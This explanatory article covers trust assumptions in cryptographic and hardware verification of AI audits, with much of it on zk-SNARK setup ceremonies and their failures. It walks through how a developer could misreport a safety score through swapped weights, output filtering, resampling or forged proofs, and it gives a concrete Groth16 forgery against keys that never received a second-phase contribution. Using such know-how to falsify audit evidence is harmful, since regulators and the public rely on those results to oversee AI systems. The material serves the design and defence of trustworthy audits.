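# Trust assumptions in verification systems for AI audits, including setup ceremonies

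## What does a verified AI audit ask its readers to trust?

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that built it, by somebody outside that company. In a verified audit, the result comes with technical evidence that other people can check: a cryptographic proof, a signed report from a secure chip, or a second run of the same computation on equipment the auditor trusts. This evidence lets readers rely less on the good faith of the company and the auditor. But every verification system still depends on certain people behaving well, certain devices working as designed or certain mathematical problems staying hard. These dependencies are its trust assumptions. Some proof systems add an unusual assumption, that nobody kept the secret used to compute the public numbers they run on. Anyone who kept it could forge proofs, so users hold a setup ceremony in which many participants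 create the numbers jointly and each deletes a share of the secret.

Few audits carry evidence of this kind yet. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that as of December 2025 most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. The paper sorts audits into four assurance levels by how much the auditor takes for granted. At the lowest level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them. The two highest levels, which aim to catch deliberate deception, were not feasible when the paper was written. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, point out that without technical evidence, readers depend on figures that developers report about themselves, or on audits of documents that developers supply and can select.

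### The parties and their secrets

Five parties matter in a verified AI audit. The developer built the model and wants a good result. The auditor designs the test and vouches for the outcome. A chip maker supplies the processors, and an infrastructure operator, often a cloud company, runs the machines that contain them. The fifth party is whoever relies on the result, whether a regulator, a customer or the public. These readers usually see only the published score and the evidence attached to it.

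The developer will not hand over the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because they were very expensive to produce and could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The auditor will not hand over the test prompts, because the developer could then train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score would partly measure memorization. Accidents are common. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that researchers had leaked 4.7 million test samples from 263 benchmarks by running their tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

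A neutral third party could in principle look at both secrets, but Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) argue in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* that there is often no candidate both sides trust, and that a suitable one would need rare expertise and strong security. Someone would also have to check the third party's work. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) calls this the "recursive oversight" problem and proposes tools that let an auditor confirm that a test ran correctly while learning only its output.

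One organisation can hold several of the five roles. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by AVERI, an auditing institute, using secret prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons. Google built the model and ran the machines in its cloud, and its services signed and verified the report on what those machines were running. The paper acknowledges that relying on Google's services to sign and verify the report increases the trust placed in Google.

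### Fourteen harmful answers, reported as five

Suppose an auditor holds 100 confidential prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a model. The model gives 14 harmful answers, but its developer would like to report 5. The count can change from 14 to 5 at several points between the model and the published score.

The developer could swap the weights by running the test on a more cautious variant of the model and publishing the result under the original's name. Variants are easy to obtain. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one laboratory privately tested 27 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and then published the top scorer. The defence is a commitment, a short published value that fixes data, such as weights, without revealing them. It is often a hash, a fingerprint computed from the whole file that changes if a single weight does. A good commitment is binding, meaning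 its maker cannot substitute other data later, and hiding, meaning nobody can recover the data from it.

The prompts need the same treatment, since someone could replace nine that drew harmful answers with nine mild ones. A hash of the prompts prevents this swap, but it doesn't ensure that the prompts are good. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) calls a score on a test nobody can see "information-free in a vacuum" and suggests attaching separate proofs about the test set's properties to the same hash.

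Somebody could also manipulate the computation, by adding a filter that blocks nine of the bad answers or by editing the answers afterwards. Because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, a developer who could repeat the test in private could also keep running it until it gave a good result. If every answer had an independent 14 percent chance of being harmful, about one run in 290 would produce 5 or fewer harmful answers.

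Someone also has to decide which answers count as harmful, and under a laxer rule nine of them could count as harmless. In the Gemini audit, AVERI's staff judged the outputs, so readers rely on their judgement. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the secure machine includes the scoring code in its hash, so relaxing the rule would change the hash.

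Even a correct score may describe a model that no customer uses. Schnabl and colleagues address this with a check when the model is used. The secure machine hashes the model it has loaded, compares the hash with the one in the published audit, and stops if they differ. Even if the weights match, the model can behave differently after a change to its hidden instructions, its filters or the tools it can reach, which Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. They also warn of "portfolio blindness", where auditors examine the flagship product but not a riskier internal version.

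### Provers, verifiers and what counts as proof

In cryptography, the prover makes a claim and supplies evidence for it, and the verifier checks the evidence. In a verified AI audit, the developer is the prover, and the verifier can be the auditor, a regulator or any reader.

Scaramuzza and colleagues write the statement behind a zero-knowledge proof as C(x, w) = y, where C is a computation broken down into additions and multiplications, x is the public inputs, w is the prover's secret (the "witness"), and y is the public output. In their example, a citizen proves that her income is below $30,000 without disclosing it. For the audit, x would contain the commitments to the weights and the prompts, along with the claimed score of 5. The witness w would contain the weights, the prompts and the answers. C would check the weights and prompts against their commitments, run the model, count the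 harmful answers, and output "true" only if the count equals 5. The committed data gives a count of 14, so the developer has no honest w that would make C output "true".

Soundness means that a false claim cannot pass the check, except with negligible probability. This stops the developer from getting a proof of 5 accepted when that claim is false. Completeness means that if the claim is true, an honest prover can produce a proof that an honest verifier accepts. Zero knowledge means that the evidence reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

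An audit that uses secure chips relies on the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. In the Gemini audit, this base extended from the chip's firmware through the operating system to the application. Trask and colleagues note that a vulnerability in any layer could in principle defeat the protection.

Arbitrum's *Trust-efficient design*, a note from a blockchain project, offers a useful template for stating trust assumptions: if some party is dishonest, then some bad outcome can happen. "Honest" here means honest, competent and diligent, so an engineer who means well but forgets to delete a key also breaks the assumption. The template can also be applied to devices and mathematics: if this chip leaks its key, or if somebody finds a fast way to solve this problem, then a false score can pass.

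### Correctness and secrecy

Relying on an audit's correctness means trusting anyone who could make a false result pass, and relying on its secrecy means trusting anyone who could read the weights or the prompts. Trask and colleagues call these properties veracity and privacy, and a system can be strong on one and weak on the other.

A zero-knowledge proof can give an auditor strong evidence about a model's score, but without some further technique it doesn't protect the test prompts from the developer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof system for language models in which the auditor is the verifier, the weights stay secret, and the test sequences are public inputs. The test sequences could be hidden from outsiders, but hiding them from the developer is harder because whoever computes an ordinary proof has to work with everything the computation uses.

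A system can also protect secrecy better than it protects the correctness of the score. Rajore and colleagues use a cryptographic method that keeps both sides' data secret, but its efficient version assumes that both sides follow the protocol, so a developer who departs from it might corrupt the score. Secrecy by itself also doesn't stop the developer from feeding in the wrong weights at the start.

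### Four families of evidence

With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover runs the model and produces a short piece of data that anyone can check. In the system of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, checking takes about 10 milliseconds per proof, but making the proof takes much more computation. They could prove the training of a small recommender system for as little as $10. In April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still called the cost prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. A month later, the organisers' report on *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) said that the gap had been closing for two years and that real-time proofs for the most advanced models looked increasingly plausible in the coming years. The correctness of a proof depends mainly on mathematics and the software that implements it, and in some versions also on the destruction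 of a setup secret.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that hides its contents from the machine's operator. The developer and auditor each send in their secrets encrypted, the test runs inside, and the chip signs an attestation, which is a report of the software it loaded. Everybody has to trust the chip maker, but the TEE adds little time. When Rajore and colleagues ran Meta's Llama2-7B on 5,153 test items, each item took 0.0535 seconds in a TEE and 0.0530 seconds without one.

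Several parties can also compute on secret shares, a technique called secure multi-party computation. To share the number 14 between two parties, its owner picks a random number below 100, say 61, and gives 61 to one party and 53 to the other. The two shares add up to 114, whose last two digits are 14, but neither share reveals anything alone. The parties compute on such shares, exchange messages that look random, and reconstruct only the final result. *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* (2020) presents this as a way for a model owner and a data owner to work together without secure hardware or a go-between. However, the technique is slow and requires a lot of communication. When Rajore and colleagues ran the same Llama2-7B test this way, each item took 12.3 seconds, about 230 times as long as in the plain run, and required about 39 gigabytes of communication.

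The simplest approach is re-execution, which means recording a computation's inputs and outputs, running part of it again on trusted equipment, and comparing the results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies this to training. The checker confirms that the stored data match hashes from the original run, recomputes one block of the model over a few steps, and rejects the record if the outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because graphics chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different sums. The system reruns the computation inside a TEE, so readers still have to trust the chip maker. Without a TEE, whoever controls the trusted equipment can read the model's weights.

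### How many people have to be honest?

Systems also differ in how many participants must be honest and careful. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, classified them this way in a 2020 essay, reposted on HackerNoon as *do trust models deserve their title*. Suppose each of five participants has an independent 10 percent chance of being dishonest or careless.

| Who must be honest | The assumption fails if | Chance of failure |
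|---|---|---|
| One named party | that party fails | 10% |
| All five | at least one fails | 41% |
| A majority of the five | three or more fail | 0.9% |
| Any one of the five | all five fail | 0.001% |

Adding participants makes a system less trustworthy when all of them must be honest, and much more trustworthy when one honest participant is enough. Setup ceremonies need only one. Wolinsky, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues named this assumption "anytrust" in *Scalable Anonymous Group Communication in the Anytrust Model* (2012) and stressed that users need not know which participant is honest. Brundage and colleagues' third assurance level relies on a similar assumption, that at least one of several auditors is honest and competent.

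The figure in the bottom row depends heavily on the five parties being independent. If they all run the same software, and it has a 1 percent chance of containing a fatal flaw, the chance of failure is at least 1 percent, a thousand times the figure in the table.

One arrangement can also follow different patterns for correctness and for secrecy. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makes of secure chip. With five makes, a reader who requires all five reports to agree will accept a false score only if all five chips fail, which is the bottom row of the table. But each chip holds a copy of the weights and prompts, so a single broken chip can leak them, which puts secrecy in the 41 percent row.

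The count doesn't cover what happens after a failure, which Buterin treats as a separate question. For an audit, it helps to ask who could forge a pass, whether anyone would notice, and whether the damage could be repaired. If the developer just announces a score of 5, only the developer can forge it, and others would notice only if somebody ran a comparable test. If a participant in a setup has kept the secret, that person can forge a proof of 5 that passes the same check as an honest one, so rechecking the proof would not expose the forgery. Leaks are the hardest to repair, because the auditor has to write 100 new prompts and nobody can make stolen weights secret again. A false score is easier to correct, as long as somebody still has the committed weights and prompts and can rerun the test.

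## Why do some proof systems need a secret to be destroyed?

Setting up some zk-SNARKs requires a secret that would let its holder forge an audit score. A zk-SNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth between prover and verifier. The shortest ones use public parameters that encode the powers of a secret number. Somebody has to know that number to compute the parameters, or several people have to know parts of it, but nobody needs it afterwards.

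Almost all practical experience with these setups comes from cryptocurrencies, where a forged proof can create money. *SoK*, a survey of trusted setups by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, reports that a leaked secret would put billions of dollars at risk in some systems.

### Committing to a polynomial

Proof systems turn a computation into polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x + 11 or x³ − 2x + 5. The prover writes each step as an equation and combines the equations into a few polynomials, so that an error in any step breaks an identity between them. The verifier tests that identity at one random point. Two different polynomials whose highest power is d can agree at no more than d points, and the verifier chooses from around 2²⁵⁵ points, so a false identity has practically no chance of passing.

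This only works if the prover can't adjust the polynomials after seeing the point. In the exchange described in zkSecurity's *Variants of KZG*, the prover commits to a polynomial, the verifier picks a point, and the prover answers with the polynomial's value there and a proof that the value is right. Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg introduced KZG, a widely used commitment of this kind, in their 2010 paper *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications*. A KZG commitment and the proof of each value are each a single encoded number, however long the polynomial is.

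E(a) is the encoded form of a number a. It is a point on an elliptic curve, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a from E(a) when a is large and random. Anyone can add encoded numbers, turning E(2) and E(3) into E(5), or multiply an encoded number by an ordinary one, turning E(2) into E(14) with a factor of 7. It is infeasible to multiply two encoded numbers to get the encoded form of their product, but an operation called a pairing lets anyone test whether the product of two encoded numbers equals the product of two others. A verifier can therefore confirm that 3 × 9 = 27 × 1 while seeing only E(3), E(9), E(27) and E(1).

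Suppose the developer's polynomial is f(x) = 3x + 11, the number of harmful answers is f(1) = 14, and the setup secret t is 10.

1. **Setup.** Somebody picks t and publishes E(1), E(t), E(t²) and so on, up to the highest power that any polynomial will need. Here E(1) and E(10) are enough.
2. **Commit.** The developer computes 3 × E(10) + 11 × E(1) = E(41). This is the encoded form of f(t), and the developer has produced it without learning either t or 41.
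3. **Open.** The verifier asks for the value at z = 1. The developer answers y = 14 and has to prove it. If f(z) really is y, then x − z divides f(x) − y exactly. Here (3x + 11 − 14)/(x − 1) = 3, so the developer sends E(3) as the proof.
4. **Check.** At the secret point, the proof should encode (f(t) − y)/(t − z), which is (41 − 14)/9 = 3. The verifier computes E(41 − 14) = E(27) and E(10 − 1) = E(9) from public values, and uses a pairing to confirm that 3 × 9 = 27.

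Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a prime number, often about 255 bits long, so division never leaves a fraction. Their polynomials can have millions of terms. In the small example, anyone could find t by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on, but a real system has about 2²⁵⁵ candidates, which is too many to search.

### Proving that 14 is 5

Now suppose the developer knows that t = 10 and wants to open the same commitment to 5. The proof has to encode (41 − 5)/9 = 4, so the developer sends E(4). The verifier computes E(36) and E(9), finds that 4 × 9 = 36, and accepts. The same division produces a passing proof for any other value.

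Without t, the developer has to divide the polynomials themselves, which leaves a remainder. Dividing 3x + 11 − 5 by x − 1 gives 3 with remainder 9, the difference between the true count and the false one. To complete the forgery, the developer would need the encoded form of 3 + 9/(t − 1), and so would have to compute E(1/(t − 1)) from the public parameters alone. Cryptographers call this the strong Diffie-Hellman problem and believe that it is infeasible. Kate and colleagues assume this when they prove that nobody can open one commitment to two different values. Somebody who knows that t is 10 can simply calculate 9/(10 − 1) = 1 and add 3 to get the forged value, 4.

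Anyone who has t can forge a proof, even someone other than the developer who knows nothing about the model. They can take the published commitment E(41), subtract E(5), divide by 9 and get E(4) without learning f. A competitor with the secret could just as easily "prove" that the model gave 90 harmful answers. Wang and colleagues note that a leak breaks the soundness of every proof system built on the commitment.

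The weights would usually stay secret, though. Someone who knows t can produce proofs that look exactly like honest ones without ever seeing the weights, so an honest proof reveals nothing about the weights, even to them. The commitment's secrecy doesn't depend on t either. Someone who knew both t = 10 and f(10) = 41 would have one point on the developer's line, and infinitely many lines pass through one point. Kate and colleagues argue more generally that a polynomial's unrevealed values stay hidden as long as the number of revealed values is less than its highest power.

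Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* draws the same distinction for Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide its users' payments. Someone who stole the setup secret could create counterfeit coins, but couldn't see other people's transactions or steal their money. A malicious setup can do more damage than a leaked secret. If its creator publishes parameters that don't have the required structure, privacy can fail too, so users need to check the structure first.

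Some other commitment schemes need no secret because their parameters don't have to be related. Anyone can hash public constants into points on the curve, and nobody will know how the points relate. KZG's parameters have to encode successive powers of one number, and the cryptographer Yannick Seurin explains that nobody can sample such a sequence without knowing the number. Wang and colleagues consider setups without secrets obviously better for security. They find that people accept the risk of a secret because systems that use one, especially those that need a new setup for each statement, have the shortest proofs and the fastest proving and checking.

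### A new setup for every test

Groth16, published by Jens Groth in 2016, has proofs of only three encoded numbers because it builds the statement into the parameters. Its setup has two phases. The first produces encoded powers of t, which any project can reuse. The second combines them into values that fit one circuit, which is a computation broken down into additions and multiplications, and mixes in a new secret. Anyone who holds this secret can forge proofs for that circuit, even if the first phase was flawless. Groth16 proofs are specific to one program (Pruden and Matlala, 2021), so changing the program requires new parameters.

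PLONK, from 2019, needs only the encoded powers of t. Without any further secret, anyone can use them to compute the verification key for each new circuit that is small enough for the parameters. Cryptographers call this a universal setup.

How often an auditor must repeat the setup depends on what changes between tests. Weights and prompts are inputs to the circuit, so an auditor can swap in 100 new prompts, or a fine-tuned version of the same model, without a new setup, as long as the new data have the same shape. The circuit itself contains the model's architecture, the number and maximum length of the prompts, and the scoring rule. Under Groth16, an auditor who doubles the number of prompts, tightens the definition of a harmful answer, or switches to a model with more layers needs another second phase. An auditor who tests five architectures and changes the scoring rule every quarter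 would need 20 second phases a year.

Each setup ceremony takes people and time. Privacy & Scaling Explorations' *Zkopru Trusted Setup Completed* (2021), from a team at the Ethereum Foundation, describes a ceremony for a project with 16 circuits. The public phase ran for 22 days and collected 5,147 contributions from 369 people. A ceremony for a single login system had over 100 participants, according to Sui's *Closing of CRS Ceremony Kickstarts the Launch of zkLogin*. The work has since become easier. Privacy & Scaling Explorations' *Retrospective* (2025) describes a toolkit that automates second-phase ceremonies and that projects had used more than 15 times.

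But a toolkit can't supply independent participants. An auditor's twentieth ceremony of the year might attract only the auditor's and the developer's staff, and readers would then have to trust at least one of them. Auditors who expect to keep revising their tests are better off with a universal setup. PLONK's proofs are longer (Wang and colleagues count seven encoded numbers and seven ordinary ones), but a few hundred extra bytes hardly matter in an audit report. Slower proving could matter more. Another option is a zkVM, or zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that an ordinary program ran and gave a stated output. Its circuit describes a processor, so a new test only requires a new program.

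Universal parameters also have a maximum size, and the ceremony with the most participants, Ethereum's, didn't produce the largest ones. *KZG Ceremony Special Contributions* (Beekhuizen and Van Epps, 2023) lists four sets of parameters from that ceremony, the largest with 2¹⁵ (32,768) powers, which is far too few for a language model. Privacy & Scaling Explorations' *Perpetual Powers of Tau Project* (2023) gives a target of over 530 million powers, enough for circuits with more than 260 million constraints (roughly, multiplication steps). A model with 7 billion weights performs about 7 billion multiplications for each word fragment it writes, so provers still have to split the computation into many proofs or find shortcuts for its large matrix multiplications.

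### How a ceremony works

In the simplest setup, one trusted person would pick t, publish the encoded powers and destroy t. The security consultancy NCC Group observes in *Security considerations of zk-SNARK parameter multi-party computation* that academic papers commonly assume such a person. In practice, the chance to counterfeit large sums might be enough to make that person dishonest. Wang and colleagues also consider giving the job to a secure chip, but point out that real chips have leaked their secrets. A setup ceremony divides the secret among many people, so that t never exists in one place.

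The participants take turns. The parameters start with t = 1, so every value is E(1). Alice goes first and picks 2 as her share. She multiplies E(t) by 2, E(t²) by 4, E(t³) by 8 and so on, then passes the results to Bob. He picks 5 and multiplies those results by 5, 25, 125 and so on. The parameters now encode the powers of 2 × 5 = 10, though neither Alice nor Bob has handled the number 10. Anyone can extend the chain with their own share, using a single formula given in alinush's *Kate-Zaverucha-Goldberg (KZG) Constant-Sized Polynomial Commitments*.

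Recovering t requires every share. If Bob picks his share at random and deletes it, Alice knows only that t is twice some unknown number. In arithmetic modulo a prime, that means t could be anything except zero. The same holds if 1,000 other participants pool their shares, because they still don't know Bob's.

Bob could also cheat by discarding Alice's work and starting again with a t only he knows. To rule this out, he has to publish an encoded form of his share. Anyone can then use a pairing to check that his first value is Alice's first value multiplied by his share, in this case that 10 × 1 = 2 × 5. The *Point verification script* from Aztec, the company behind a privacy network on Ethereum, runs this check on a chosen participant and the next one. Further pairings can confirm that the remaining values are true powers, for instance that 100 × 1 = 10 × 10. In many ceremonies, participants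 also prove that they know their shares, which stops them from cancelling earlier shares they have never seen. None of these checks can detect whether Bob kept a copy of his share.

The organisers publish the contributions in a transcript, usually with the participants' signatures. Ethereum's transcript is 242 megabytes (Ethereum Foundation, 2024). Aztec told its participants that they didn't need to check the server or earlier participants during the ceremony, as long as they confirmed afterwards that their own randomness was in the published result. A participant who has done this, and is sure that their share was random and has been deleted, doesn't need to trust any other participant. Everyone else has to verify the whole chain of contributions and then decide whether they trust at least one participant to have done the same.

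The last participant can try many shares and keep the one that gives the final parameters some feature they like. Many ceremonies therefore close with a random beacon, a public number that nobody could have predicted when the last participant acted. Privacy & Scaling Explorations suggests using the hash of a future Bitcoin block. The organisers apply the beacon as if it were one more share, so a beacon of 7 would turn t from 10 into 70. Because the beacon is public, it adds no secrecy, but it stops the last participant from choosing the final parameters.

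Participants can delete their shares as soon as their turn is over. In Groth16's second phase, they repeat the process with new shares, and at least one participant in that phase must also be honest.

### One honest participant

Nobody can verify that a participant has deleted their share of the secret. Digital data can be copied, so a participant could film the destruction of a laptop while keeping the share on a memory stick. Wang and colleagues mention that quantum computing could in theory allow proofs of deletion under specific conditions, but no ordinary computer can provide one. The organiser of Zcash's 2016 ceremony acknowledged in Electric Coin Company's account that all six participants could have colluded and staged the ceremony, including the video footage. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who was one of the six, told readers who didn't trust him to stop reading, because he couldn't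 prove that he hadn't colluded.

The parameters are therefore secure only if at least one participant chose a random share, kept it secret and destroyed it. Suppose each participant has only a 10 percent chance of doing all three, which is far more pessimistic than the 10 percent chance of failure used earlier. If participants fail independently, the chance that all n of them fail is 0.9ⁿ. For 6 people that is 0.53, so the setup is more likely than not to be insecure. For 20 people it is 0.12, and for 75 it is about 0.0004.

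This calculation doesn't hold if the participants all use the same software, as with the five parties in the earlier example. If that program leaks everyone's shares, adding hundreds more people who run it doesn't help, even if they are all honest.

The exponent should count only independent participants, so collusion reduces it. If 6 people control all 75 contributions, the chance of failure is back at 0.53. The Ethereum Foundation found that many contributions to its ceremony came from linked addresses controlled by single entities, despite a rule that an address must have a history of past transactions. The Foundation argued correctly that these extra contributions did no harm because they still added randomness, but they also added little assurance. The number of contributions is therefore only an upper limit on the number of independent people. Aztec recommended choosing participants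 with as few social and geographical ties as possible. It wanted a mix of well-known people, whose long histories would be hard to fake, and strangers from around the world.

The Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing the KZG Ceremony* (2023) names two ways its setup could break: every participant colludes, or every implementation of the software has a bug. A combination of the two could also break it. If a flaw in the most popular program exposed the great majority of the shares, an attacker would need only the remaining participants to be corrupt or careless.

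### From six participants to 141,416 contributions

Zcash held its first ceremony in 2016 and then replaced the protocol, as Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC* recounts. Later organisers built on the new design.

| Ceremony | Dates | Contributions | How participants disposed of their shares | Organiser's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zcash launch | 22–23 October 2016 | 6 | Deleted them from machines that had never been online; Todd also burned his machine's electronics | Electric Coin Company |
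| Zcash Powers of Tau (first phase) | November 2017 to April 2018 | 87 | Many destroyed their hardware | Electric Coin Company |
| Zcash Sapling (second phase) | May to August 2018 | Over 90 | Not described | Electric Coin Company |
| Aztec Ignition | 25 October 2019 to 2 January 2020 | 176 | Each had to destroy their own random number | Aztec |
| Perpetual Powers of Tau | 2019, still open | 85 by January 2025 | Each disposed of their own | Privacy & Scaling Explorations |
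| Ethereum KZG | 13 January to 8 August 2023 | 141,416 | Web page did it automatically; some burned, smashed or shot their storage | Ethereum Foundation |

The six participants in the 2016 ceremony each worked in a different place. Zooko Wilcox, who led the company, was one of them and chose the other five because he trusted them. Each participant bought a new computer, removed its wireless hardware before switching it on and never connected it to a network. They used write-once discs to move messages between this computer and an online one, so that investigators could later inspect everything that had gone into the offline computer. The company kept the date, the software and some of the participants' names secret until the ceremony was over.

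Todd ran his machine in a car while driving around British Columbia, with cameras recording. The software was supposed to hold the share only in working memory, so he reasoned that switching the machine off should have erased it. In case a copy had survived, he took the laptop apart and heated the electronics with a propane torch until they were black. He had also argued that some stations should keep their machines, because nobody can check a destroyed computer for tampering.

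NCC Group took part in the ceremony under a false name and examined its station for signs of an attack. Electric Coin Company's *Ceremony Audit Results* says the consultants also attacked a copy of their machine and extracted part of its memory through a port with direct memory access. They found no compromise of the original machine, but Electric Coin Company stressed that such an examination can't prove that none occurred.

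Todd mainly criticized the software. Every station ran the same program from the same disc image, and he knew of no independent audit of how the company had built it. Until there was one, he wrote, the ceremony was "crypto hocus pocus". If he was right, the 2016 parameters depended much more on that one program than on the honesty of six people. Zcash has since replaced those parameters, and a flaw in the underlying cryptography, unrelated to the ceremony, turned out to have been a danger too.

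The old protocol couldn't handle many more than six people. Participants had to guard their shares for the whole ceremony, and anyone dropping out could disrupt it. Under the new protocol, people could join at any time and needed to hold a share only during their own turn. This allowed 87 contributions to the first phase, with more variety among them. Andrew Miller and Ryan Pierce generated random numbers from radioactive material aboard a plane. Filippo Valsorda wrote his own version of the software in a different programming language, so a bug in the standard code would not necessarily have exposed his share.

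Ignition doubled the number of participants to 176, and each computed 100.8 million points. Aztec's *How the Ceremony Works (Basic Version)* tells participants that they must destroy their random number afterwards. Aztec let them write their own software or use an offline machine. But it gave less time to people who had registered without personal contact with the company, and it recommended only its standard program to them. The participants were therefore probably not all independent of each other.

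Perpetual Powers of Tau stays open to new contributions, so a project that doubts the earlier contributors can add its own share and use the resulting parameters. This is attractive to an auditor or regulator, who can then rely on their own staff and equipment instead of trusting 85 strangers. The new parameters apply only to proofs made after the change. The files are about 100 gigabytes, so contributors need a large server, and those who rent one must trust the cloud company not to read the server's memory. A project that uses Groth16 must also hold a second phase of the ceremony. In 2024, the blockchain project Aptos started its own ceremony from a first-phase file with 54 contributions and a beacon.

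Ethereum's organisers made contributing easy by providing a web page that generated the share, did the calculation and discarded the secret in less than a minute once a participant's turn came. The drawback was that many participants relied on the same page. The organisers commissioned two security audits, and volunteers wrote independent programs in languages including Java, Go, C++ and C#.

The organizers also set aside the first half of April 2023 for 14 special contributions with unusual sources of randomness. One came from a satellite. Another team set off four pounds of explosive, used the recorded tremor as its source of randomness, and then shot the storage device with a rifle. Two participants filmed the fizz of Belgian beer and smashed their flash drive with a hammer. Beekhuizen and Van Epps explain that varying the hardware, software and randomness makes it less likely that one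 fault affects everybody, and that detailed records tied to real reputations are hard to fake. For a reader who only needs to believe that one participant was honest, these 14 documented contributions are probably better evidence than the other 141,402.

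## How have trusted setups failed, and can a destroyed secret come back?

A trusted setup can fail in four ways. Somebody may keep the secret, the organisers may skip a step, or they may publish values they should have withheld. Somebody may also compute the secret from the public parameters long after everybody has deleted their shares. In each case, a developer whose model gave 14 harmful answers could obtain a proof that passes verification but reports only 5. These failures differ in how easy they are to detect and in when forgery became possible, which determines what happens to certificates already issued.

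### Somebody keeps the secret

Setup ceremonies exist to prevent anyone from keeping the secret. This failure is the hardest to observe, because nobody can verify that a participant has deleted their share. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes two incidents from February 2026 as the first known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits, and neither involved a kept secret. That is only weak evidence that no secret has been kept, because a careful forger would have left little trace.

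Outsiders can at least check whether a ceremony made it hard for one group to hold every share. L2BEAT, a group that rates the risks of Ethereum-based systems, proposes a traffic-light scale for this in *The trusted setups framework for ZK Catalog*. To avoid a red rating, organisers must invite the public, use open-source software and collect at least 30 contributions. They must also publish every contribution with an identifier for its contributor, such as an email address or GitHub name. L2BEAT points out that without identifiers, nobody can detect whether the organisers made all the contributions themselves. A green rating requires 150 contributions, though L2BEAT concedes that both thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

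When L2BEAT proposed the scale, it gave a red rating to the Groth16 ceremony for SP1, a zkVM, because the organisers ran it privately with too few contributions. An auditor and a developer who ran a second phase by themselves would get the same rating, even if both were honest.

Someone who holds the secret can show that they have it, without revealing it, by publishing a passing proof of something impossible, such as 101 harmful answers to 100 prompts. But a holder who plans to profit from forging proofs has good reason to hide that they have the secret.

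### Somebody skips a step

Veil Cash and FoomCash both used Groth16, and both went live without any contributions to the second phase of their setup. Veil Cash let people deposit and withdraw cryptocurrency on the blockchain Base without revealing which deposit was theirs. FoomCash was a lottery on Base and Ethereum. Both teams used snarkjs, a popular toolkit that first creates a verification key with placeholder values, but neither team ran the next command needed to mix in a secret share.

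A Groth16 verification key contains encoded forms of four numbers, called alpha, beta, gamma and delta. The verifier combines other values in the key with the public inputs to get the encoded form of a fifth number, X. In an audit, X would depend on the commitments and the claimed score. The proof consists of three encoded numbers, A, B and C, and the verifier accepts it if

A × B = alpha × beta + X × gamma + C × delta.

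Each second-phase participant multiplies delta by a secret share and leaves gamma unchanged. In snarkjs both start as the encoded form of 1, so they stay equal if nobody contributes. A forger can then make a proof without any weights, prompts or answers by copying alpha and beta from the key as A and B and setting C to −X, which makes the last two terms cancel. If alpha is 6, beta is 7 and X is 20, the forged proof is (6, 7, −20), and it passes because 42 = 42 + 20 − 20.

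If participants had changed delta to 4, the forger would need C = −20/delta = −5, but couldn't compute its encoded form without knowing delta. Someone who had kept all the second-phase shares could compute it easily.

A reader can spot a skipped second phase by comparing the verification key entries that snarkjs labels "vk_gamma_2" and "vk_delta_2". If they are identical, anybody can forge proofs. If they differ, somebody contributed, but it could have been a single developer who kept the secret share.

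The person who exploited Veil Cash made 29 withdrawals of 0.1 ether in one transaction, emptying the pool of its 2.9 ether, which zkSecurity values at about $5,000. According to Rekt's *Default Settings*, the same person later returned the money. Far more was at risk at FoomCash, about $1.4 million by zkSecurity's detailed account. White-hat researchers, who exploit flaws to protect the owners, removed more than 99.9 percent of the tokens before a thief could take them. A member of zkSecurity's team led the rescue on Base, and another researcher acted independently on Ethereum.

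Honest proofs still pass under a defective key, so a team that tests only with honest proofs won't notice the defect. A security review can miss it too. Pashov Audit Group had audited Veil Cash, but Rekt reports that the audit didn't cover the contract containing the verifier. zkSecurity admitted that this could have happened to one of its own clients, since its reviews often leave out deployment, and promised to insist on checking deployment code in future.

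After the two incidents, the security company Dedaub searched many Ethereum-compatible blockchains for verifiers with the same defect and found none with significant recent activity or money at stake. Dedaub could do this because verification keys on blockchains are public. If an AI auditor keeps the key in a private report, outsiders can't check it this way. An auditor who runs 20 second phases a year could also forget the command during any of them.

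### The setup publishes too much

Zcash's 2016 setup would have been insecure even if all six ceremony participants had deleted their shares. Electric Coin Company's *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* (2019) traces the problem to the academic paper behind Zcash's first proof system, BCTV14. The paper's procedure for generating the parameters mistakenly produced extra encoded values that honest provers never used. A dishonest prover could use them to bypass one of the verifier's consistency checks and turn a proof of one statement into a proof of another that the verifier would accept.

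The parameter files that Zcash's software used left out the extra values. But the ceremony followed the paper's procedure, so its transcript contained them, and the company had put the transcript online soon after the launch. Outsiders could use it to check the ceremony, but also to forge proofs.

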